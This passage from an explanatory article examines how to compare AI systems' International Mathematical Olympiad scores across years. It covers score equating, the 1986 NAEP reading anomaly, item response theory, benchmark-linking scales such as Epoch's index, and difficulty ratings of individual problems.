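$$\frac{\sqrt{0.922 \times 0.078 \times \left(\frac{1}{630} + \frac{1}{609}\right)}}{12/609} \approx 0.8 \text{ points}.$$

The numerator is the uncertainty in matching the percentile ranks, and the denominator is the share of 2024 contestants who scored 29. A gain of 1.4 is less than two standard errors above zero, so it's weak evidence of any improvement.

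A real difference in ability between the two years' contestants would matter more. Suppose the best contestants of 2025 would have scored two points more on the 2024 paper than the best contestants of 2024 did. Then the 35 scored by Google's 2025 system would convert to 31.4, and the gain over its 2024 systems would more than double to 3.4 points. If the 2025 contestants were two points worse instead, the 2025 system would score slightly below the 2024 systems.

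The perfect score of 2026 gives a clearer result. Seven of the 666 contestants also scored 42, so its percentile rank corresponds to about third or fourth place in the 2024 field, where contestants scored between 36 and 38. On the 2024 scale, the three AI results are therefore 28, 29.4 and between 36 and 38, so nearly all the improvement came in the second year.

This last conversion is based on the scores of a handful of people and may well be too low. It gives a smaller gain than the ten to thirteen points that the medal boundaries suggested, because it can't put a perfect score above the best human contestants. RedNote's system might have solved every problem in 2024 too, but equipercentile equating treats it as no better than the students who tied with it.

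### What a fair conversion requires

Psychometricians usually set five requirements for equating. One is that the papers must test the same construct, meaning the same knowledge or skill, since otherwise a converted score has no clear meaning. Matching ranks in a chess tournament with ranks in a spelling contest, for example, doesn't tell us how well a chess player can spell. IMO papers broadly meet this requirement for students because they all draw on the same areas of school-level mathematics.

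The papers must also be equally reliable. A reliable paper gives a person about the same score each time they take it. A ten-question quiz and a two-hundred-question exam can cover the same material, but a weak student is more likely to get an unusually high score on the quiz, and converting the scores cannot remove that advantage.

Symmetry means that converting a score to the other paper and back returns the original score. This rules out a tempting alternative, which is to use regression to predict a person's score on one paper from their score on the other. If the correlation between the two papers is $\rho$, the prediction is

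$$\hat y = \mu_Y + \rho \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x - \mu_X).$$

This is the linear equating formula with an extra factor of $\rho$, which pulls the prediction towards the average. Predicting back applies the factor a second time. With a correlation of 0.8, a score ten points above average comes back as 6.4 points above average. Regression gives the best guess about an individual's score, but it doesn't give a pair of equivalent scores.

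The fourth requirement is equity, which means that no candidate should have a reason to prefer one paper to the other. Formally, for every level of ability $\theta$, the converted score must have the same distribution as the score on the other paper:

$$P(e(X) \le y \mid \theta) = P(Y \le y \mid \theta) \quad \text{for all } y.$$

The American psychometrician Frederic Lord argued in 1980 that the equity requirement makes equating either impossible or unnecessary. A simplified version of his argument applies to two IMO papers. Suppose a contestant could get any whole number of points from 0 to 42 on either paper, even if some scores are very unlikely. Equity requires the 43 possible scores on one paper to convert to the 43 possible scores on the other, with higher scores staying higher. The only way to do this is to convert each score to itself, so the conversion changes nothing.

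Every contestant must then be as likely to get any given score on one paper as on the other. Papers that meet this condition are already interchangeable, so nobody needs to equate them, and no conversion can satisfy equity for papers that don't. The exception in Lord's argument is for perfectly reliable papers, on which a given ability always produces the same score, but no real exam is perfectly reliable.

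Exam boards still equate scores because an imperfect conversion is usually fairer than none. They can aim for a weaker form of equity, in which candidates of the same ability can expect the same converted score on average, whichever paper they take. They also write every paper to the same specification, so the conversion has little to correct. The IMO jury has less control over difficulty, and the gold boundary differed by six points between its 2024 and 2025 papers. Lord's argument means that no better formula could make those two papers interchangeable, but the figure of 29.4 can still be useful.

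The last requirement is that the conversion be the same in every population. A board might calculate it separately for boys and girls, or for students from different regions, and check that the results agree. If they don't, the papers differ in a way that affects one group more than another, and a single conversion will be unfair to one of the groups.

When the candidate is a machine, the weakest point of this conversion is that the figure of 29.4 comes entirely from school students' results. Applying it to Google's system assumes that the 2025 paper was 5.6 points easier for the system too. If the paper was no easier for AI, all seven points of the rise were real progress, but if it was eight points easier, the 2025 system was worse than the 2024 ones. We can't tell from human scores which is true, however many contestants there are.

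### How an anchor failed in 1986

Repeated questions don't guarantee a sound comparison either. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to track standards over time. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) reported that NAEP's 1986 data suggested a substantial fall in reading performance at ages 9 and 17, but a slight improvement at 13.

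NAEP's officials didn't believe the drop in reading scores was real. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported that its director, Archie Lapointe, thought the whole country would have noticed a real decline of that size. Scores in other subjects looked normal, and so did the reading scores of 13-year-olds. Officials asked test publishers and state education departments about other reading tests, and those tests hadn't shown a similar drop.

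Finding the cause was harder. The assessment tested about 100,000 pupils, so chance was an unlikely explanation. Officials examined the sampling methods, statistical procedures and types of question. They also considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, on a day of testing, had upset some pupils. None of these explained the results, and NAEP held back its planned report on reading trends.

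The US Education Department appointed a 15-member panel under Edward Haertel of Stanford University to investigate. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports the panel's finding that pupils took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and had to answer more questions about their backgrounds. The panel thought these changes might have hurt weaker pupils in particular, because the gap between low and high scorers had widened considerably. An earlier review by ETS, which ran the assessment, had looked only at averages and missed the widening gap.

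The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores had been too high. States had recently made it harder to graduate from high school, which may have led more weak students to drop out. The 17-year-olds still in school to take the test would then have been better readers on average, even if no one's reading had improved. If so, both the tests and the groups taking them had changed between the two years.

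Jeanne Chall, a reading researcher at Harvard, disagreed with the rest of the panel. She argued that the decline was real and pointed to changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics, which teaches children to read by sounding out letters. Haertel replied that the curriculum doesn't change fast enough to explain so large a drop in two years. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about what is plausible, and the two sets of scores couldn't settle the question.

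An experiment in 1988 did more to settle the question. NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to a sample of pupils. The pupils were all from the same year, so a change in national reading standards could not explain a difference in scores between the versions. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*.

Zwick and colleagues concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and had recovered by 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). The large drops had probably appeared because the 1986 test put the 1984 questions in a different context. This changed how hard the same questions were. Their lesson was: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Even so, they didn't think anyone fully understood the 1986 results,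 and NAEP again left them out of its report on trends.

NAEP has since kept its questions in fixed blocks, so that a repeated question always appears alongside the same others. The changes that distorted its 1986 results were small compared with those between Google's two IMO entries, which differed in the time allowed and the language of the problems. Even if the two IMO papers had shared a problem, any difference in the results on it could have come partly from those changes.

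### Exams without anchors

Some exam systems compare years without repeating questions. In England, students take GCSEs at about 16 and A-levels at about 18. Teachers use old papers for practice, so the exam boards can't reuse questions from them. Instead, the boards use the candidates' earlier results, under rules set by the regulator, Ofqual. For GCSEs this has mainly meant national tests taken at age 11, and for A-levels it means GCSE results.

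The calculation replaces the anchor with a covariate, meaning some other piece of information about each candidate's likely ability. Suppose that last year half the candidates had high marks in their earlier exams, and 40% of these got a top grade. Of the other half, 10% did. The overall share was therefore 25%. If 60% of this year's candidates have high earlier marks, the board would predict

$$0.6 \times 40\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 28\%.$$

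The board then sets the boundary for the top grade at the mark that 28% of this year's candidates reached. A harder paper lowers that mark, and a stronger group of candidates raises the share who get the grade.

In general, if $P$ is last year's group, $Q$ is this year's and $c$ is a level of earlier attainment, the predicted chance of a result $x$ on last year's paper is

$$P(X = x \mid Q) = \sum_c P(X = x \mid c, P)\,P(c \mid Q).$$

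This assumes that candidates with the same earlier results would do equally well on the same paper, whichever year they took it. If teaching improves across the country, candidates will do better than their earlier results predict, and the boards will mistake the improvement for an easier paper. Ofqual introduced the National Reference Test partly for this reason. A sample of GCSE students has taken it in English and mathematics every year since 2017, except in 2021 because of the pandemic. Most of its questions stay the same, so it provides the anchor that the exams lack.

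The earlier exams may also have changed in difficulty. Vařejková and colleagues studied this problem with simulated data modelled on a national school-leaving exam. They used the type of school, whether a candidate was taking the exam for the first time, and the score on another test. When that other test was harder in one year, the usual method gave biased results. Equating the other test first reduced the bias, especially when its scores were closely related to main exam scores.

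Sometimes the boards don't have this information at all. The government cancelled the tests for 11-year-olds in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, so the boards had no test results from that age for the students who took GCSEs on the normal timetable in 2025 and 2026.

This approach would be difficult to use at the IMO. Its contestants come from about 110 countries, each with its own way of selecting a team, and they have no earlier exam in common. Some have competed at a previous IMO, but they are not typical of the field.

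English exam boards also ask senior examiners to compare scripts with marks near the proposed boundary to scripts from the same boundary in earlier years. If this year's work looks better or worse, the examiners can recommend a different mark for the boundary. This method doesn't depend on the candidates being equally able from year to year, but the examiners have to use their own judgement to allow for the difficulty of the questions.

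Examiners tend not to allow enough for differences in difficulty between papers. Good and Cresswell, who studied English examiners in the 1980s, found that they were too generous to candidates who had taken an easier paper and too harsh on those who had taken a harder one. A complete answer to an easy question looks more impressive than a partial answer to a difficult one, even when the candidate who gave the partial answer is better. Anyone comparing Google's scripts from 2024 and 2025 could easily make the same mistake, since the 2025 script has five complete proofs and the 2024 script has four, one of them for a problem that almost no contestant solved.

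## Position three: put problems and solvers on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) uses the results to estimate how much harder one question was than another, which examiners who compare scripts have to judge by eye. It gives every problem a difficulty and every solver an ability on the same scale, and calculates a solver's chance of solving a problem from the gap between the two. Anyone who knows how hard the problems on two papers were can then turn a score on either paper into an ability, and compare abilities instead of scores.

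The hard part is building a scale that covers both papers. One year's results show how difficult the problems were only relative to the people who sat that paper, so something has to connect the two years. The IMO repeats no problems and has few repeat contestants, but AI systems can sit more than one paper without changing in between, so their results can provide the connection.

### From solved or unsolved to seven marks

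The simplest IRT model comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. If a solver has ability $\theta$ and a problem has difficulty $b$, the chance of solving it is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

A solver whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, two units to 88% and three to 95%. The odds of success are $e^{\theta - b}$, so each unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every problem. The opening section also subtracted difficulty from ability, but here the difference is converted into a probability, so the result stays between 0 and 1.

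*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes the many-facet Rasch model, which adds terms to the formula for other factors that may shift scores systematically. For example, the IMO's own markers graded Google's 2025 solutions but not OpenAI's. A term for marker strictness could adjust for this if both sets of markers had graded some of the same scripts.

Problems also differ in how sharply they separate strong solvers from weak ones. The two-parameter model therefore gives each problem a discrimination $a$ as well as a difficulty:

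$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

A solver one unit above the problem's difficulty has an 88% chance of success when $a = 2$ and a 62% chance when $a = 0.5$. A problem that depends on one unexpected idea may have low discrimination, because strong contestants sometimes miss the idea and weaker ones sometimes find it.

The three-parameter model adds a lower limit $c$ for questions that even very weak solvers sometimes get right:

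$$P = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

On a multiple-choice question with four options, $c$ is around 0.25. On the AIME, an American school contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a blind guess is right one time in a thousand. IMO problems require complete proofs, which nobody produces by guessing, so $c$ is close to zero and the two-parameter model is enough.

All three formulas treat a problem as either solved or unsolved, but an IMO problem has eight possible marks. The partial credit model, which the psychometrician Geoff Masters introduced in 1982, replaces the single difficulty with seven steps, $\delta_1$ to $\delta_7$, one for each mark. Between neighbouring marks it works like the Rasch model: among solvers who get either $k-1$ or $k$ marks, the odds of the higher mark are $e^{\theta - \delta_k}$. Multiplying these odds together gives the chance of each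 mark from 0 to 7:

$$P(X = k) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} (\theta - \delta_j)\right)}{\sum_{h=0}^{7} \exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{h} (\theta - \delta_j)\right)}.$$

A mark of 0 has no steps to add, so the sum is zero. IMO marks cluster at the two ends of the scale because markers give little partial credit. The model can reproduce this by making the early steps hard and the late ones easy, so that most solvers who get beyond the first few marks get all seven.

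According to *CalibratedRubric* (2026), a question with $L$ possible marks can carry up to $L - 1$ times as much information as a pass/fail question with the same discrimination, if the marks are meaningful and well separated. An IMO problem, marked from 0 to 7, could therefore carry up to seven times as much, but the real gain must be far smaller when most contestants get 0 or 7.

A simpler method is to divide the mark by seven and fit the two-parameter curve to the resulting fraction. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) fits the same curve to another fraction, the probability that a language model assigns to the correct answer. The method requires only that the curve gives the right average response at each level of ability.

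### Two imaginary papers

The imaginary papers A and B below loosely follow the 2024 and 2025 IMO. Paper A has two hard problems, while paper B has an approachable problem 3 and a nearly hopeless problem 6. A solver of ability 1.5 takes both papers, and the Rasch model gives the solver's chance of solving each problem.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Problem 6 | Expected total |
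|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A, difficulty | −1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 3 | |
| Paper A, chance | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 3.3 |
| Paper B, difficulty | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 5 | |
| Paper B, chance | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 4.3 |

The solver's chances add up to 3.3 problems on paper A and 4.3 on paper B. On average, the same solver gets almost one more problem on paper B, or about 6.5 points at seven points per problem. The difficulties are made up, so they don't show how much Google's systems improved, but a difference like this between the papers could by itself produce nearly all of the systems' seven-point rise.

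Paper B isn't easier for everyone. A solver of ability 4 can expect to solve 5.3 problems on paper A and 5.2 on paper B, because paper B's hopeless problem 6 lowers the expected score most for someone who solves nearly everything else.

The calculation can also be done in reverse, to estimate a solver's ability from its score. Under the Rasch model, the best estimate is the ability at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number. Putting that ability into the formula for the other paper gives the solver's expected score on that paper.

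| Solved on paper B | Estimated ability | Expected on paper A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 6 | no finite value | – |

Solving four problems on paper B indicates the same ability as solving three on paper A, but solving five on B indicates almost the same ability as solving five on A. A system that solved four problems on paper A and then four on paper B would seem not to have changed, even though its estimated ability had fallen from 2.2 to 1.1.

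These estimates are very rough because they rest on six problems each. The standard error of an ability is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j P_j(1 - P_j)}},$$

which comes to 1.1 for four problems on paper A and 1.9 for five on paper B. A perfect score is worse still. However high the ability, the expected total stays just below six, so the estimate runs off to infinity. Statisticians have adjusted methods that return a finite number, but the number then depends on the adjustment. RedNote's 42 points in 2026 would therefore give a lower limit on its ability and very little else.

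### Estimating everything together

Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so an analyst has to estimate them together with the abilities. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if solver $i$ solved problem $j$ and 0 if not, and let $P_{ij}$ be the chance of success. The probability of the whole table of results is

$$L = \prod_{i,j} P_{ij}^{x_{ij}} (1 - P_{ij})^{1 - x_{ij}},$$

and one common method looks for the abilities and difficulties that make $L$ as large as possible. Takayama and Shimizu search in alternating steps. They hold the problems fixed and improve the abilities, then hold the abilities fixed and improve the problem parameters, and repeat until the numbers settle. In the two-parameter model, ability and discrimination multiply each other, so the search can settle on an answer that isn't the best one available.

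The scale has no natural zero, so an ability of 0 does not mean no ability. If we add 10 to every ability and every difficulty, each gap $\theta - b$ stays the same, and so does every probability. In the two-parameter model the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the discriminations leaves the probabilities unchanged. The analyst has to choose the zero and the unit, for instance by setting the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

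For the same reason, no analyst can put two unconnected contests on one scale. Suppose that different people sat the 2024 and 2025 papers. We could add any number $c$ to all the 2025 abilities and difficulties and leave the 2024 ones alone:

$$(\theta + c) - (b + c) = \theta - b.$$

If two years have no problems or solvers in common, adding the same amount to every difficulty and every ability in one year leaves the results exactly as probable as before, however large the fields are. A problem used in both years, or a solver who entered both with unchanged ability, would help, because shifting only one year would then change some of the probabilities.

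The analyst can instead assume that the two groups of solvers were equally able, as in equivalent-groups equating, but IRT doesn't make that assumption any safer.

### Linking through common solvers

Suppose an analyst fits papers A and B separately and sets the average difficulty of each to zero. The true averages are 1.08 and 0.58, so the solver of ability 1.5 has an estimated ability of 0.42 on paper A's scale and 0.92 on paper B's. If the solver was an AI system that did not change between the papers, the apparent gain of 0.5 must come from the scales. Subtracting 0.5 converts any ability on paper B's scale to paper A's. A new system with an ability of 2.0 on paper B's scale would have 1.5 on paper A's.

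With several common solvers, the analyst averages the shifts. If the units may also differ, the conversion becomes $\theta_A = k\theta_B + m$. Like linear equating, the mean–sigma method sets $k$ and $m$ so that the common solvers have the same mean and standard deviation on both scales.

An AI system whose developer froze it before either paper existed is a nearly ideal common solver, because it was not trained on the problems and retains nothing from the first paper when it attempts the second. Open-weight models, whose files are public, are especially suitable because anyone can run them years later under the same conditions. A company can change or withdraw a model it offers only online.

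The system also needs the right level of ability. A solver of ability −3 would solve an average of 0.27 problems on paper A and 0.35 on paper B, so its results would be almost all zeros and would hardly show which paper was harder. This is a serious obstacle for the 2024 and 2025 papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best language model released before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on it. General-purpose models from before July 2024 would probably have been no more useful on the IMO.

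A system that solves every problem is no better for linking papers, and GPT-5.5 came close to that with 98% on the 2026 American olympiad. The most useful models score in between, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with 47% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 74% on the same contest. Unchanged copies of these models could help link the 2026 IMO paper to the 2027 one.

Returning contestants are usually of the right ability, but their year of training distorts the link, as it does in equating. Suppose they would score 0.5 units higher on paper B's scale than on paper A's without any improvement. If they improved by 0.3 units between the papers, they would score 0.8 higher. An analyst who assumed their ability hadn't changed would subtract the full 0.8 and underestimate every new system's ability by 0.3.

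Linking can be very accurate when there are many connections. The Duolingo English Test changes its questions continually. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) linked four three-month periods of the test through repeated questions. Each period had tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. They first screened out repeated questions that didn't fit the link, dropping the worst tenth and refitting up to five times. The linked difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data.

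### Codeforces as a running scale

The programming website Codeforces has kept a similar scale going for years. It holds frequent contests with new problems, and many of the same people enter again and again. Each has a rating $r$, and the site takes the chance that contestant $i$ finishes ahead of contestant $j$ to be

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

This is the Elo formula from chess, which is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of the problem and a different unit. One unit of ability on the scale above is about 174 Elo points.

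Before a contest, the formula gives each entrant an expected place, which is one plus the sum of the chances that each other entrant finishes ahead. Afterwards the site takes the geometric mean of the entrant's expected and actual places, finds the rating that would have given that mean as the expected place, and moves the entrant's rating about halfway towards it. For someone who was expected to come 100th and came 25th, the target is the rating that gives an expected place of 50th. Because the update uses places instead of scores, a hard contest doesn't lower ratings overall.

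Codeforces rates problems as well as contestants. A problem's rating is roughly that of a contestant with an even chance of solving it, so users can compare a problem from 2020 with one from 2026. A developer can put an AI system on the same scale by running it on past contests and finding the rating that best fits its results.

The regulars connect the contests, and they improve over time just as returning IMO contestants do. Codeforces updates their ratings after every contest, so they improve only a little between updates, but these improvements can add up over many years. If all the regulars improve at the same rate, their places and ratings stay the same, and a rating of 2400 represents more skill than it used to. Codeforces ratings are therefore better for comparing people and systems in the same period than for measuring progress over a decade.

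### A Rosetta Stone for benchmarks

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which researchers test AI systems, raise the same difficulty as yearly papers. New ones replace those that have become too easy, so an old model and a new one have often taken none of the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put both models and benchmarks on one scale with the formula

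$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ determines how steeply scores rise with capability. This is the two-parameter model applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single problem.

The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because a model needs results on several to connect them well. They then fitted the parameters to the scores, with a small penalty on large values. To fix the scale's zero and unit, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

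GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scored 2.65. The leading models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A year of such progress would take a model from 50% to 63% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and from 50% to 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 4.

Progress also seemed to speed up in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. But the method for detecting such changes found an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, when Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data that had none. The overall trend is much more reliable, with a median of 0.54 units a year over 100 fits, each using a random selection of the benchmarks.

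An IMO paper could be added to the scale as another benchmark if enough of these models took it. But Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well so far. The difficulty of a new olympiad paper would probably be overestimated too if most models did badly on it.

Epoch AI now maintains the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index combines IRT with Bayesian modelling, which attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. The index also has a new zero and unit. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150, though any other two numbers would have worked as well. Epoch AI also converts the index back into an expected score on each benchmark to make it easier to interpret, much as the table above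 converts an ability into a score on paper A.

### Linking thousands of questions

Ho and colleagues had to work with total scores because results on individual questions are often not public. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used results on individual questions from more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks. Fitting the three-parameter model to a whole benchmark at once would have taken too much computation, so they split each benchmark into 6 to 50 subsets of at least 100 questions and fitted the model to each subset separately.

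Each subset then had its own zero and unit, like papers A and B. Every model had answered every question, which testers can rarely arrange with people, so all the models could act as common solvers. The mean–sigma method used their results to put the subsets on one scale.

Their system, ATLAS, uses the scale to shorten tests. After each answer it updates the estimate of the model's ability, then picks the next question at random from the five that are most informative at that level. It stops when the standard error is small enough. On HellaSwag, a benchmark with 5,600 usable questions, it needed an average of 41 questions to come within 0.16 units of the estimate from the full set.

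Models with the same raw score sometimes have different estimated abilities. Two models answered 83.3% of the WinoGrande questions correctly, but Li and colleagues estimated their abilities at 1.2 and 0.6. The first had done better on the harder questions, which in this case also discriminated better. The Rasch model would have given them the same ability, because its estimates depend only on how many questions a solver gets right. For the same reason, it would give Google's 2024 systems no extra credit for solving problem 6 instead of problem 5.

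### MathArena's expected performance

MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics, faces a problem much closer to the IMO's. It regularly releases new editions of its tests, and in August 2026 it made two of them, ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv, harder on purpose. ArXivMath asks for answers to questions from recent research. BrokenArXiv asks for proofs of false statements, and a model gets full marks for pointing out that the statement is false. Models had become so good that the organisers began to favour questions that had been open until a recent article settled them. These made up 25 of the 57 questions in the August edition of ArXivMath.

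Not every model has taken every edition, so Dekoninck and colleagues fit the two-parameter model to individual questions. They include results from contests that MathArena has since retired, because these help to connect old models with new ones. A model's expected performance is its average over the current questions. It uses the model's actual score $s_{mq}$ on each question that the model attempted and the predicted score $p_{mq}$ on the rest:

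$$E_m = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{q \text{ attempted}} s_{mq} + \sum_{q \text{ not attempted}} p_{mq}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of current questions. On this measure o4-mini, the best model in May 2025, gets 17.6%, and GPT-6.1 Sol gets 80.6%. Each figure refers to the same set of questions, so the harder editions don't hide the improvement.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the predictions by withholding a model's results on one edition, refitting the scale and predicting the withheld score. Across 258 such cases, the average error was 5.5 percentage points. That is small enough to separate o4-mini from GPT-6.1 Sol, but too large to settle a close ranking. On a 42-point paper, the same error would be 2.3 points, more than the 1.4-point lead that Google's 2025 system had over its 2024 systems after equating.

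The August 2026 revision also let models run calculations on a computer, and on ArXivMath it replaced the older answer-checking program with a language model. A model that took editions before and after August was therefore not quite a fixed solver, and NAEP's experience in 1986 suggests that such changes can matter. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the choice of software for running a model made little difference, but this doesn't show how much the models gained from having tools at all.

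### Does one number describe an AI system?

On all these scales, each solver has a single ability, so a better solver has a better chance on every problem. AI systems don't always behave that way. In Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, two models differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction.

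Google's 2024 result also fits the Rasch model poorly. Under the model, if a solver solves exactly one of two problems, the odds that it was the easier one depend only on the gap in difficulty. Judging by the British team's marks, those odds were about 17 to 1 in favour of problem 5 over problem 6, yet Google's systems solved problem 6 and not problem 5. That could happen by chance, but we would also expect it if difficulties estimated from human results didn't apply to these systems.

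Some of the irregularities come from the test's format. Luo and colleagues studied 1,348 models and found that many did better when the right answer was a particular letter, or "Yes" rather than "No". When they removed the estimated effect of this from the scores of two models with similar totals, one rose hundreds of places and the other fell hundreds. Olympiad proofs have no answer letters, so this problem wouldn't arise at the IMO, but a system that is much better at geometry than at combinatorics would still produce irregularities.

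There is also good evidence for a dominant general ability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in benchmark scores among leading models. One possible reason, according to *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026), is that language models all start by learning to predict text from the internet. The choice of benchmarks also may not matter much. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), Epoch's index correlated at 0.95 with an index built from different benchmarks.

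These results are about general-purpose models, so they give weaker support for putting specialised systems on the same scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's warning that a narrow model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its field. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 were narrow in this way, so a scale built only from olympiad problems would suit them better than a general index.

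Giving each solver several abilities would be more realistic, but it takes more data. An earlier project, TinyBenchmarks, estimated up to 15 abilities from only 395 models, and Li and colleagues found that its model fitted the results very badly. Their own single-ability model had an acceptable or good fit on all five benchmarks. IRT also assumes that, after allowing for ability, success on one question is unrelated to success on another. Li and colleagues tested this and found a notable relation in at most about 2% of pairs. IMO results may break this assumption more often, since a contestant who spends three hours on problem 2 has little time left for problem 3.

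### Too few solvers and too few connections

For olympiad papers, the shortage of suitable AI systems is probably a bigger obstacle than the single ability. Suppose that ten frozen systems sat two papers once each and had an even chance on every problem, which is the most informative case possible. The estimated shift between the papers would still have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{1}{1.5} + \frac{1}{1.5}\right)} \approx 0.37,$$

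where 1.5 is the sum of $P(1-P)$ over six problems. The shift between papers A and B was only 0.5.

Running each system 16 times on each paper would reduce the error to about 0.09. But Takayama and Shimizu point out that repeated runs of one model don't create new independent solvers. The extra runs would give a precise comparison of the papers' difficulty for those ten systems. If the ten were all versions of the same two or three models, the papers' relative difficulty might be quite different for other systems.

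Li and colleagues tested how well a scale works for unfamiliar models. They fitted it without any of the 321 models in the Mixtral family, then used it to estimate those models' percentage scores on ARC, a science test. The average error was about 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 when the withheld models were chosen at random. It was also 4.4 points when they fitted the scale to models from before May 2024 and applied it to later ones. These results are encouraging, but the study had about 3,000 models, and only a handful of systems have been tested on an IMO paper under documented conditions.

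Missing results are another problem. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that IRT recovered the true ranking better than simple averages when many results were missing, but most of its tests used simulated data that followed the two-parameter model, which gave IRT an advantage. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated one capability for each model from many benchmarks and found that, in real data, the precision can also vary greatly from model to model.

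Values on two scales can't be compared directly when too few results connect them. Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch's index, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The web summary *Epoch AI* explains that few results connect the internal data with the public data, so Anthropic's values aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, even though both use the same method.

A more basic objection is that the estimates depend on which systems and tests went into the fit. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this by rating the questions themselves. They wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model rates each question using the scales' written descriptions. Because the ratings are based on what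 the question requires, they don't change when new systems appear, and a paper can be rated before anyone sits it.

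## Position four: judge the individual problems

Zhou and colleagues rate questions by what they require, regardless of who answers them. Under the fourth position, judges do something similar by hand for a competition paper. They ignore the total score and compare each problem a system solved with the hardest problem AI had solved before. A harder problem, or one that needs a kind of reasoning AI had not yet shown, counts as progress. Another problem of a familiar kind counts for much less, even if solving it earns the system a gold medal.

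Contestants can get the same total by solving problems of different difficulty. Google's systems scored 28 in 2024 by solving two easy problems, a medium one and a very hard one. A contestant who solved both easy problems and both medium ones also scored 28. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what new things AI can do.

This approach doesn't assume that the contestants of two years were equally good, and it doesn't require anyone to keep an old AI system unchanged. But its conclusion depends on how accurately someone judges the difficulty of each problem.

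Greg Burnham argued for this position in two articles for Epoch AI, published shortly before the 2025 IMO and three weeks after. In the second, he argued that Google's and OpenAI's gold-medal scores were little evidence of progress, because the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. He took the problems' difficulty ratings from a scale by Evan Chen, a coach of the American IMO team.

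### How Chen rates a problem

Evan Chen's *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) rates the difficulty of every IMO problem since 2000 from 0 to 60, in steps of 5. Few problems get more than 50.

| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| 5 | Very easy, but still up to the standard of the IMO |
| 15 | Students from the top ten countries solve it comfortably |
| 25 | Medium: the lowest rating at which members of top teams might struggle |
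| 35 | The hardest that should appear as problem 2 or 5 |
| 40 | No country should get full marks on it |
| 45 | Only a handful of students usually solve it |
| 50 | "Brutal": fewer than about five students solve it |

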